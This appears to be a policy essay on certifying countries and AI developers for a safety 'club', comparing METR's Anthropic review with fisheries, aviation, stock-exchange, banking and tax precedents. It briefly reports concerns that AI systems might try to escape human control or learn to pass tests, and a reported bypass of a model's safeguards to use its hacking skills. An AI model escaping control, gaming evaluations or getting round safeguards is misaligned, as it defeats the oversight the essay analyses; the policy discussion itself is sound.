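An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. This is a concern with the auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord. METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict had to review the person's work.

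Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. A club could remove the financial conflict by collecting the fee from the developer and choosing the assessor itself. The social ties would be harder to avoid, because few people understand frontier models well enough to assess a leading developer, and many of them probably know each other.

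The assessor also depends on the developer for access. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. After an earlier pilot review in 2025, it wrote that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game them.

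Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier compared such teams to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A club would be in a stronger position than METR, because it could bar a developer from members' markets if the developer turned away the club's assessors.

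Better access would not make up for missing methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature. She points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on the existing tests. On that risk, a certificate might show only that the developer had run the usual tests, and a national regulator would have the same problem.

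A developer's certificate can also go out of date. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies have quietly retreated from some safety protocols. Relocation is a particular danger because a developer could earn its certificate in a country that protects whistleblowers and then move its staff to one that doesn't. Its written policies would be the same, but an employee would risk more by reporting a problem. The certificate should therefore lapse when a developer moves its headquarters, training or weights. Country certification handles this automatically, because a developer that leaves a certified country loses the access that came with it.

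A developer can't guarantee a commitment that its government may forbid it to keep. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the US government in 2026 asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" and directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. Both interventions were meant to reduce risk, but a government with that much influence could also tell a developer to keep foreign assessors out or to hide an incident from them.

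A home government can also help by forcing a company to disclose more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. METR had no subpoena power, so it could only ask for evidence.

### A hybrid with a second route

A club could normally certify countries but let a developer from an uncertified country apply on its own, with stricter proof required. The table lists possible terms and compares them with METR's work at Anthropic, which METR never intended as a certification.

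| Condition for a developer applying alone | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The club chooses the assessor and pays it from the developer's fee | Anthropic did not pay METR but decided whether to let it in |
| The assessor sees everything it asks for | Anthropic could decline requests |
| The assessment covers the whole corporate group and all seven duties for frontier developers | It covered one question at one company |
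| The club and the developer agree in advance on what may stay secret | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| The home government promises not to obstruct the assessor or block incident reports | No such promise |
| The certificate expires after a year, or sooner if the developer moves | A report with no certificate attached |

Requiring the promise from the home government would exclude some careful developers through no fault of their own. But without that promise, the club could not rely on anything a developer agreed to disclose.

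The club would also need a way to punish a developer whose home country's law doesn't bind it. It could require a deposit and keep the money after a serious breach. Like a fine, the deposit would have to exceed what the developer could save by skipping safety tests, so it could be hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up probably couldn't afford that, though a giant company could.

The assessments would take a lot of skilled work. METR's took about 27 person-weeks for a single question. If each of the seven duties needed as much, assessing one developer would take about 3.7 person-years and assessing ten would take about 37. That is nearly a year's work for everyone the EU's AI Office had working on AI safety in the summer of 2026. This route is feasible for a handful of frontier developers but not for hundreds of smaller ones.

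The developer should get only benefits that the club can take back, such as permission to sell AI services in members' markets. It should not get chips, because its home government could seize them, but it could rent computing power in members' data centres, where the provider can cut it off.

### Whether the hybrid weakens the incentive to legislate

The second route could let governments avoid passing safety laws. Suppose access to the club is worth $10 billion a year to a country, $8 billion of it from one large developer, and an adequate safety law would cost the country $3 billion a year. Without the second route, the country gains by passing the law. If the large developer can get full access on its own, the law would add only the smaller developers' $2 billion, which is less than it costs. The large developer might also lobby against the law, because passing it would open the club's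 markets to domestic rivals.

The club can limit this effect by giving developers that apply alone only part of the usual benefits. Let V be the value of full access to the country, s the share that belongs to developers certified alone, a the fraction of the usual benefits they get, and C the yearly cost of the law. The country gains from passing the law if:

V × (1 − s × a) > C

| Benefits for a developer certified alone | Value still at stake | Worth passing a $3 billion law? | Worth passing a $6 billion law? |
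|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 40% of the usual | $6.8 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 80% of the usual | $3.6 billion | Yes | No |
| All of the usual | $2 billion | No | No |

The more the law costs, the more the club has to reduce the benefits it offers developers. The club won't know the true cost, and a government that wants better terms for its developers will exaggerate it. If the club reduces the benefits too much, no developer will apply.

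The calculation also assumes that the government responds to lost trade. A deadlocked legislature may pass nothing however much trade the country loses. Letting developers apply alone then doesn't weaken any incentive to legislate, and it gives the club some verified practice it would otherwise lack. A developer that has to pay a large deposit and admit assessors every year might also lobby for a national law to escape both, and stricter terms for applying alone make this more likely.

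But a careless developer has no reason to apply for certification. If it sells only at home or publishes its weights for free, it doesn't need access to the club's markets, and criminals can still use its models against the club's members. Only its own government can regulate it directly, so the club should give certified developers clearly fewer benefits than certified countries, even if a few careful companies get less than they deserve.

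## When the importing state judges foreign rules alone

If certified countries get the best terms, the simplest arrangement is for the state whose market or chips are at stake to decide which countries qualify. The EU does this when it lists the foreign carbon schemes it recognises. Governments have been judging each other's rules on fish, airlines and stock exchanges for much longer. In 2025 and 2026 the United States also decided alone who abroad could have its AI chips and models, though foreign AI safety rules played no part in either decision.

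### Marine mammals in 2,500 fisheries

American law bans imports of fish caught by methods that kill or injure more marine mammals than US standards allow. Congress passed the ban in 1972, but the government had no general procedure for applying it until 2016. NOAA Fisheries' *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025) explains that the exporting country's rules must be "comparable in effectiveness" to the American ones, which is much the same standard as the one for shrimp and turtles.

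The exporting government has to supply the proof. It must first show that it prohibits fishing crews from deliberately killing marine mammals, or that it can certify that its exports did not involve such killing. It has to show little more for fisheries with at most a remote chance of catching a mammal by accident. For the others, the agency considers how dangerous the gear is (gillnets are a particular concern), what the country does to reduce the harm, and whether the local seal or dolphin populations can withstand the deaths. The application covers ten kinds of information, including how many animals live in the country's waters and how many die in its fisheries each year.

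In September 2025 NOAA Fisheries published findings for 135 countries and territories. It approved every fishery in 89 of them, some fisheries in 34 and none in eight. Another four, including Iran and Venezuela, had not applied and also lost access. The findings run until the end of 2029, but a country that failed can reapply at any time.

Yemen, after a decade of war, passed the test for all its fisheries, while Ireland and South Korea passed for only some. No governance index would rank the three countries that way, but this test depends heavily on which gear a country's boats use and which animals live nearby. An AI club could also judge a country one activity at a time. It might accept a country's rules for chatbots that run only on developers' servers but reject its rules for open-weight models.

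The agency was also fairly lenient. It considered each country's resources and used the first round partly to build basic knowledge. In *Marine Mammal Protection Act NOAA Fisheries Lets Foreign Fishermen Off Easy*, the Southern Shrimp Alliance, a group of American shrimpers who compete with the imports, objects that Peru's shrimp fishery passed without an observer programme. The State Department had revoked Peru's turtle certification because its protections were no longer comparable. Both findings could be right, since the two tests concern different animals. But without observers, it is hard to see how anyone could know how many marine mammals the shrimp boats kill.

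The 2016 rule gave countries five years to prepare, and the agency then postponed the deadline three times. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions*, the agency banned fish during this period only from some fisheries in Mexico and New Zealand, to protect the vaquita porpoise and the Māui dolphin. Environmental groups had sued before both bans. They also sued over the general delay, and a settlement in January 2025 set the final timetable. That October, American seafood companies sued to challenge bans on 240 fisheries in 46 countries. The bans still took effect on 1 January 2026, more than nine years after the rule.

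### Rating aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992, according to Cozen O'Connor's *FAA Modifies International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2022). It rates every country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flights with an American airline. The FAA assesses the authority's ability to supervise airlines, not the airlines themselves. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) describes two grades: Category 1 for a country that meets international standards and Category 2 for one that doesn't. American officials normally visit the country but may also use other reliable sources.

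The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency whose audits were a model for Trager and colleagues' proposal. OPSGROUP's *The Mexican Downgrade* explains that the FAA and ICAO look for the same eight elements of good oversight, including legislation, operating regulations and a working state authority. ICAO reports how fully a country has implemented them and flags urgent failings, but it can't stop a flight. The FAA gives a single grade, which has commercial consequences.

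The two bodies' judgments can therefore differ. In 2015 ICAO flagged serious failings in Thailand's oversight, and the FAA put the country in Category 2. ICAO withdrew its flag in October 2017, but the FAA kept Thailand in Category 2 until April 2025. The two decisions didn't quite contradict each other, because ICAO had found only that Thailand had dealt with the urgent problems. Still, Thai airlines couldn't open new routes to the United States for seven and a half years after ICAO withdrew its flag.

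A downgrade freezes a country's access without ending it. When Mexico fell to Category 2 in 2021, its airlines kept their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*. Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023. A freeze might suit an AI club when a country's safety regime has weakened but no model has yet caused harm. The country's developers could keep selling their current models, while the club blocked new ones, which are usually more capable and so more dangerous.

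The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) reports that 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 and offers this as broad evidence that the programme works. Fear of a downgrade may well have led some aviation authorities to improve. But the FAA rates only countries whose airlines have some business with the United States, so the figure may leave out many of the weakest authorities.

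### How Switzerland lost its recognition

Since January 2018, EU law has restricted where EU investment firms may trade shares that also trade in the EU. They must use EU trading venues or foreign ones that the European Commission recognises as equivalent. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/2047* (2018) lists four conditions for recognition:

- Exchanges need authorisation and face effective, continuing supervision.
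- Clear rules govern which securities they may trade.
- Companies that issue securities regularly publish information for investors.
- The law prevents insider dealing and market manipulation.

The Commission went through Swiss law article by article, including the regulator's powers to audit exchanges and revoke licences, and found that it met all four. The decision took effect on 1 January 2019 and expired on 30 June.

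The short term had to do with a separate treaty negotiation, not with how Switzerland regulated its exchanges. Since 2014, Switzerland and the EU had been negotiating an agreement on how to apply and update their roughly 120 treaties. The foraus paper *Last-Minute Christmas Gift With a Catch* reports that a leaked draft of the first recognition, from November 2017, had no time limit. The version the Commission adopted a month later lasted one year and made renewal depend on progress in the negotiations. The European Commission (2017) justified special treatment by citing unusually close commercial ties, noting that every share in the Swiss top 20 index also traded in the EU.

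In June 2019 the Swiss government asked for clarifications on state subsidies, wage protection and free movement in a proposed treaty with the EU, and the Swiss parliament then told it to seek improvements. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019) explains that the European Commission saw this as a lack of commitment and let its recognition of Swiss law lapse. The Commission had found that law equivalent six months earlier, and it ended the recognition because the treaty had stalled.

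Switzerland responded by forbidding EU venues to trade Swiss companies' shares. Since those shares no longer traded in the EU, EU law no longer stopped EU firms from buying them in Zurich. Basar (2019), in *Minimal Disruption In Swiss Equity Trading Volumes, So Far*, reports that more than 300 shares left EU venues on 1 July, with only a small fall in Swiss trading that week. The Swiss government ended the measure in May 2025 because the EU had revised its law, but Switzerland was still seeking recognition (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list*, 2025). A country that depends on an AI club for advanced chips would rarely have such an effective countermeasure.

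The Swiss case also shows a risk of granting access for limited periods. An expiry date requires a new review of a regime, but it also let the Commission end recognition without finding the rules deficient. An AI club could avoid this by publishing the technical finding separately from the decision on access. Access would then continue unless the adjudicator named a condition that the country no longer met. Members could still exclude a country for political reasons, but they couldn't present that decision as a finding about safety.

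### Speed, burden and the courts

An adjudicator that acts alone can take months or years. The Commission took less than five months to renew its assessment of Switzerland after the German regulator asked it to. The FAA assessed Malaysia in April 2019, held talks in July and announced a downgrade in November (FAA 2019). The fisheries findings took nine years because the agency had to collect evidence about thousands of fisheries from governments that often had little of it. An AI club could start with the few countries that have frontier developers, so its workload would be closer to the FAA's.

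The burden on the foreign state also depends on who collects the evidence. Counting dolphins along a whole coastline is expensive, and the American fisheries agency leaves that job to the applicant. The FAA sends its own assessors, and it offered Mexico experts and resources to fix the problems its assessors found. If an AI club required every applicant to submit model evaluations, it would exclude many countries that have no government testers and no companies with dangerous models. The fisheries rule treats low-risk fisheries more lightly, and a club could likewise ask less of a country with no frontier developer, provided the country had some way of noticing when one arrived.

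American aviation officials know how to supervise airlines because they do it at home. A state that imports AI may have no such experience. The US federal government has skilled model testers at CAISI but doesn't enforce a frontier safety law, so it would be judging foreign regulators on work its own officials have never done.

Courts helped end the delays over fish, but the lawsuits came from environmental groups and American importers, not foreign governments. An excluded country may therefore need somebody in the importing state with a reason to take up its case. Switzerland had little to argue in court, since the Commission's position is that no country has a right to recognition even if it meets every condition. EU judges have been stricter about privacy, and in 2015 and 2020 they struck down decisions accepting American data protection. A foreign government can also complain to the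 WTO, but the shrimp dispute took about five years from the first complaint to the final ruling.

### American decisions on chips and models

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 set different chip limits for different buyers. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the terms.

| Who wanted the chips | Amount allowed | What earned it |
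|---|---|---|
| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | No limit | Strong technology protection, and a technology sector aligned with US security and foreign policy interests |
| Buyers without special status in most other countries | Up to 50,000 advanced chips per country | No special condition |
| The same, where the government had signed an arrangement with Washington | Up to 100,000 per country | Alignment with the US on export controls, clean energy and technology security |
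| An approved company based outside the countries of concern | Up to 320,000 over two years | Security and trust standards for the company |

The table does not include foreign AI safety law. The White House hoped that agreements between governments would spread "shared values" about developing and using AI, but it named only export controls, clean energy and technology security as subjects for alignment. A country's energy policy could therefore help double its allowance, but requiring developers to test their models could not. The security standards for companies mattered for safety because they were meant to keep chips and model weights away from adversaries, but they gave no credit for a government's own rules. Because the Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect, nobody knows how well the sorting would have worked.

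A much blunter order came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, then its most capable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

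The reported trigger was a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior administration official blames the company's reaction to the warnings.

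One legal ground for the order was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Yet the order applied to every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost access along with users in countries with no AI rules or testers. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the government published no criteria and at first made no exceptions for allies.

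Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. All three conditions concern the company, so no foreign government could have restored its citizens' access by improving its laws. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but the order lasted only eighteen days, less time than most courts need to decide such a case.

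At the G7 summit in France, the commerce secretary proposed privileged access to the latest models for "trusted partners", according to an article published by CEPA, a think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski think the conditions for such access could include limits on technology cooperation with China, security commitments or purchasing decisions. A list built on those terms would rank countries by their alignment with Washington, as the 2025 rule largely did, rather than by how comparable their safety rules are.

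### The argument for judging alone

A single state can act without waiting for a treaty, an international secretariat or the consent of other members. If a foreign developer released a model that could help amateurs attack hospitals, a government with the necessary powers could bar it from the market the same day. The June order shows how fast this can be, although Commerce saved much of the time by not publishing criteria, giving notice or examining foreign rules.

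The importing state also bears much of the risk. If it accepts a weak regime, its own hospitals may be attacked, so it has a strong reason to examine the evidence closely. Members of a committee, by contrast, might approve an ally's application as a favour, knowing that most of the harm would fall elsewhere. Voters and domestic courts can also hold a national regulator to account more easily than an international body. A state that judges alone can still be reasonably open to foreign applicants. The fisheries agency approved about nine-tenths of the fisheries it examined, no doubt partly because American companies wanted the fish.

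### Costs that fall on others

The state that judges alone bears only some of the consequences. Let G be its own gain from admitting a country, F the foreign country's gain, H the expected harm to itself, and T the expected harm to everyone else. It will admit the country if G > H, but the world as a whole benefits if:

G + F > H + T

Suppose admission would bring the importing state $2 billion and the foreign country $8 billion, but would be expected to cause $5 billion of harm, all of it to the importing state. The importing state would refuse, although the total gain is twice the harm. A state selling chips could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it earned $6 billion from a sale and expected $5 billion of harm to itself, it would approve the sale even if other countries faced another $20 billion of harm.

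A leading American AI developer would gain if Washington excluded its foreign rivals, which also creates a bias that the fisheries case mostly lacked. There, American restaurants and importers wanted foreign seafood and had the means to fight a ban. Aviation has some of the same rivalry, but the FAA measures other countries against standards they have accepted by treaty. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so a government that judged alone could more easily favour its own companies.

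Excluded countries also look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier models with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because the United States could deny others the GPS signal in a crisis. After the June order, European politicians called for European frontier models for much the same reason. If a club withholds access arbitrarily, fewer countries may need what it offers after some years, and it would then have less influence over their safety rules.

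The problems multiply when each club member judges separately. If ten members each assessed 20 applicants, they would need 200 reviews instead of the 20 they would need if they shared the work, and few governments have enough experts for even a handful. An applicant might have to prove the same point ten times in ten formats. The members would also reach different verdicts, and the most lenient one could decide whether a country gets chips. If nine members refused to sell to a country, it could still buy what it needed from the tenth, as long as that member had enough to sell.

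## When a club body or fellow members judge

Club members could avoid duplicate reviews and conflicting verdicts by judging applicants together. Bank regulators and tax officials already judge one another's rules this way. In 2014 the bank regulators gave the European Union a bad grade, which carried no penalty. In 2026 the tax officials approved an American system that works differently from the agreed one, after the United States threatened countries that taxed its companies.

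### How bank regulators grade one another

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for internationally active banks, such as how much capital they must hold. It can't make law, so each member has to write the standards into its own rules. Since 2012 the members have checked one another's work. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes a process of about a year:

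1. The jurisdiction under review compares its own rules with the standards.
2. The committee's secretariat chooses assessors who are independent of that jurisdiction. A review of the main capital rules typically needs six, plus a senior official to lead them.
3. The assessors list the deviations from the standards and estimate the effect of each, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60 per cent of the assets concerned.
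4. They propose grades. The jurisdiction can comment, but the team doesn't negotiate with it.
5. Three or four reviewers from outside the team check that the grades fit the findings.
6. The committee approves the report by consensus, and a footnote records any minority view. The jurisdiction can speak at the meeting but takes no part in the decision.

The four grades are compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant. They depend on how much the deviations could harm financial stability or fair competition between countries' banks. Strict rules in one area can't make up for a gap in another, and the overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the grade for the worst part. An AI club could borrow both rules to avoid the main weakness of an averaged index.

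The Basel assessors read the rules but don't check whether supervisors enforce them or banks follow them, so a country with mock compliance of the kind Walter found in Asia could still get a good grade. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank look at supervision separately.

### The EU's grade in 2014

The Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules in 14 parts in its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014). Eight parts were compliant, four were largely compliant, one was "materially non-compliant" (the old name for the third grade) and one was non-compliant because the EU exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge. The committee graded the EU materially non-compliant overall.

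Averaging the grades for each part would have given the EU a better overall grade. With three points for compliant and none for non-compliant, its average was 2.4, closest to "largely compliant". Under the current guidance, one non-compliant part is enough to cap the overall grade at the one the EU received.

The Basel Committee rated the United States "largely compliant" in a report published the same day. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* notes that the EU was the only jurisdiction reviewed by then with such a poor result. Nine of the committee's 27 member countries and territories were in the EU at the time, so peers can evidently publish a harsh finding even when it concerns a third of them.

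The finding had few consequences for the EU, however. The committee couldn't fine it or shut its banks out of foreign markets, and the current handbook still contains no penalty. More than ten years later, EU law still includes the derivatives exemption. Publicity has worked better elsewhere. The committee reported in 2014 that many jurisdictions had amended their rules after an assessment. Some fix gaps while the assessors are still at work, so that the first published grade reflects the change. Under the current handbook, a jurisdiction that improves its rules later can ask for a better grade. If the committee agrees, it publishes an updated report alongside the original.

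### How a minimum tax becomes "qualified"

The global minimum tax is meant to make multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. If a subsidiary pays less, the country where it earned the profit can collect the difference. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

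Suppose a subsidiary has €100 million of profit that counts under the rules and pays €5 million in tax, €10 million less than the rules require. If the host country has a "qualified" top-up tax, it collects the €10 million and the parent's country must give credit for it. If the tax isn't qualified, the parent's country can collect the €10 million itself. Recognition therefore has a direct cost for other governments, as it would in a club that sells chips.

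More than 55 jurisdictions have adopted the global minimum tax. If each reviewed all the others, that would take almost 3,000 reviews. Instead, they use a common procedure in the Inclusive Framework, a group of 147 countries and jurisdictions that works through the OECD. The OECD's *Qualified Status under the Global Minimum Tax* (2025) explains that a government first certifies that its own law achieves the agreed results and sends the other members a description. Any member can ask questions. If nobody asks any, or the answers resolve them, the law gains temporary qualified status.

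Members can refuse that status only by "consensus minus one", so a single objector can't prevent the refusal. An applicant that objects would need just one other objector to keep its status. If the members can't agree, they accept the government's own certification but can bring forward a full review, which should normally start within two years of the law taking effect. A country that fails the review loses its status only from then on.

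The procedure is generous to applicants, but a mistake mostly costs other governments some tax revenue for a few years. If an AI club sent chips to every government that certified itself, it couldn't get them back from those that later failed the full review.

### Making room for the American system

The United States has its own minimum tax on companies' foreign profits. The rate of 14 per cent is close to the global minimum of 15 per cent, but Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) explains that it applies to a company's worldwide average and not to each country separately. Suppose a company earns $100 million in each of two countries, and pays $30 million in tax in one and nothing in the other. Its average rate is 15 per cent, so it owes nothing more under the American tax. A country-by-country minimum of 15 per cent would cost it another $15 million.

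President Trump rejected the global tax deal in January 2025. Congress then drafted a "revenge tax" on companies from countries that taxed American companies in ways it considered unfair. In June the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the two taxes that apply when the host country doesn't collect enough, and Congress dropped the revenge tax. Twenty-eight countries, including China and four G7 members, still objected that summer, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD's 'Side-by-Side' Tax Deal for US Critiqued by 28 Countries* (2025). Yet the whole Inclusive Framework adopted the "side-by-side" arrangement on 5 January 2026.

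The arrangement is open to any country that meets the criteria, which Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) sets out:

- a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent
- a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 per cent on a substantial part of large groups' income
- a broad tax on foreign profits, with strong controls on profit shifting
- no material risk that its large groups pay less than 15 per cent on their overall domestic profits or their overall foreign profits
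- credit for other countries' qualified domestic top-up taxes
- laws enacted before 1 January 2026, or by a later date set under the agreed procedures

The word "overall" in the fourth criterion lets in the American system, which allows a company to offset low taxes in one country with high taxes in another. The original rules were meant to stop this offsetting.

A comparability test is meant to allow different means to a similar end. The OECD's *Central record of legislation with transitional qualified status* also recognises that countries may have "alternative ways" of ensuring a 15 per cent rate. The problem is that the members knew which country had to pass before they wrote the criteria. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) explains that the G7 and then the G20 had asked for a way to coexist with the American system.

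Milin and Georges argue in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* that the criteria exactly match existing US policy. They write for the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against corporate tax avoidance, and doubt that the United States meets even these criteria after its recent tax cuts. Bruegel concludes that fear of American retaliation prevailed. Tax Justice Network complains in *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* that the OECD has no rules for collective decisions, so outsiders can't find out who supported the deal.

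The United States did give something up. It tightened its own minimum tax, as the Cato Institute points out, and American companies still have to pay the domestic top-up taxes of 46 jurisdictions, including most low-tax ones. Without a compromise, the system might have collapsed. The United States could lose its status if it cut its corporate rate below 20 per cent or abolished its domestic minimum tax.

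The second route clearly exists because of power. It will be easier to judge whether the route is fair when another country applies, which it can do in 2027 and 2028. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* mentions China, India and Brazil as possible applicants. If the members turned down a system much like the American one, the criteria would look like an excuse. The members have promised to review by 2029 whether the arrangement distorts competition or encourages profit shifting.

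Basel's assessors could be frank partly because their grade did the EU so little harm, whereas the tax officials were under threat while deciding about billions in revenue. A club that controls advanced chips should expect pressure more like what the tax officials faced.

### Three ways to organise the decision

An AI club could give the decision on access to a permanent secretariat with its own inspectors. It could follow the Basel Committee and send teams of officials from member states, then have the members vote on the teams' findings. Or it could have independent experts establish the facts and leave the decision to ministers.

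| | Secretariat decides | Peer teams report, members vote | Experts find facts, ministers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if its funding is secure | Limited, because assessors return to jobs in their own governments | Good for the findings, weak for the decision |
| Expertise | Has to hire scarce specialists | Can borrow working regulators and model testers | Can hire or borrow |
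| Speed | Fast once it has staff | About a year in Basel | Ministers can delay after the experts finish |
| Confidentiality | Secrets stay with one staff | Officials of rival governments see them | Secrets stay with the experts |
| Trading favours | Members can lean on its leaders | Members can swap votes | Members can still swap votes, but anyone can compare the result with the findings |

A secretariat looks like the most impartial judge, and Trager and colleagues' proposed International AI Organization would need something like one. But members would have to let its officials deny their allies access. Members would also fund the secretariat, which could expose its staff to pressure. World Bank staff came under pressure over China's ranking while the bank was asking governments for capital.

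Peer teams bring practical knowledge but require many experts. If 20 applicants each needed a team of seven, the size Basel uses, a club with ten members would have to fill 140 places, or 14 per member. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain. Basel assessors sign a confidentiality agreement with the jurisdiction they review, but an AI developer may not trust such an agreement when the assessor is an official whose government supports its main competitor.

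For AI, it is best to separate fact-finding from the decision on access. A small group of experts could read inspection files and test transcripts under strict rules, then publish which conditions the country meets. Ministers could still go against these findings to admit an ally or exclude a rival, but they would have to explain why.

### Voting rules, recusal and appeals

Members can trade favours by supporting each other's weak allies. Suppose a club of ten decides by simple majority. Admitting a weak applicant is worth $3 billion a year to the one member that is its ally, and costs each of the other nine $500 million in expected harm. On its own, each such applicant would lose nine votes to one. But six members with one ally each could agree to admit all six. Each of the six would gain $3 billion from its own ally's admission and lose $2.5 billion from the other five, for a net gain of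 $500 million. The four remaining members would lose $3 billion each.

If admission required eight votes, the same bargain would need eight members and eight weak applicants. Each member would then gain $3 billion and lose $3.5 billion, so the deal would fail. It could still work if the gains were larger, so a higher threshold makes such deals harder but not impossible.

Requiring unanimity would be too strict. If each of the ten members had a 10 per cent chance of objecting for reasons unrelated to safety, and they decided independently, a fully qualified applicant would win everyone's approval only 35 per cent of the time. With a threshold of eight votes, it would succeed 93 per cent of the time.

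A state shouldn't vote on its own case or supply the experts who examine it. Excluding every member with a commercial interest is harder, because the members with frontier developers usually know the most, and those developers usually compete with firms in the applicant country. Those members could submit evidence and vote, but the club should choose its experts from elsewhere.

The Basel Committee has a Peer Review Board for disputes during an assessment, but the committee's chair normally sits on it. A club that withholds valuable benefits needs an appeal panel whose members had no part in the case. The panel could correct errors of fact or procedure within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and send the case back. It shouldn't make the political decision, or governments would fight as hard over appointments to the panel as over admissions.

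### Provisional status, expiry and new reviews

Provisional status would let a country benefit from a new law before the country has an enforcement record. The tax system accepts even draft laws, but an AI club should wait until the duties are in force. It should also give provisional members only benefits it can withdraw, as it should with developers certified individually.

An opponent could abuse an expiry date by delaying the review. Under the tax rules, a country can lose its temporary status if the full review doesn't start on time, even when the country didn't cause the delay. A club could extend access automatically when its own experts are late, and freeze new benefits when the country has withheld evidence.

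Some events need review before the expiry date. After a serious incident, the experts could have a few weeks to find out when the national regulator learned of it and how it responded. They would recommend suspension only if the response showed a weakness in the regime, since a country that reports an accident promptly shouldn't do worse than one that hides it.

A new generation of models should also trigger a review if it can do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't. Basel's assessors consider whether a harmless deviation could become serious within the next three years, but nobody can look that far ahead for AI. A full review lasting a year might end after the models it examined were out of date, so the new review should cover only the duties that the new capability affects. If a country's models become much better at hacking, for example, the experts could recheck its rules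 on testing, weight security and incident reporting, and leave its whistleblower law for the next full review.

### Who could do the work now

The ten-member network of government AI institutes has the most relevant technical skills. Its mandate, as the UK's AI Security Institute explains, is to improve the science of evaluation, and it has run joint tests of models. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name, and the UK government took over as coordinator. The network has no mandate to judge laws or enforcement, and China isn't a member. Its members are government bodies with national loyalties, and CAISI has been open about this.

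The OECD knows much more about comparing laws. It adopted principles for AI in 2019 and collects voluntary reports from developers on how they manage risks. China isn't an OECD member but takes part in its tax framework, so the OECD could also host AI work by a group wider than its membership. But it has no team for testing frontier models and no mandate to grade AI safety regimes. After the side-by-side deal, some governments would also doubt that it could resist US pressure. Many developing countries already prefer to negotiate on tax at the United Nations.

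On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The proposal does not yet have an agreed text, inspectors or the power to examine a country. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but the panel's job is to summarise research. A UN body can audit states, as the UN's aviation agency does, but those audits required an aviation treaty.

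A UN body would have the widest legitimacy for setting standards and finding facts, but it would be poorly suited to deciding who gets a club's chips, because the excluded countries would belong to it too. For its first reviews, a club would probably have to create a small expert body, borrow testers from the institutes and copy the OECD's system of written questions from all members.

### Do the founders have to pass?

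Basel began its assessments with two of its most powerful members, publishing preliminary reports on the EU and the United States in October 2012. In the tax framework, by contrast, the members wrote a second set of criteria that the most powerful country already met.

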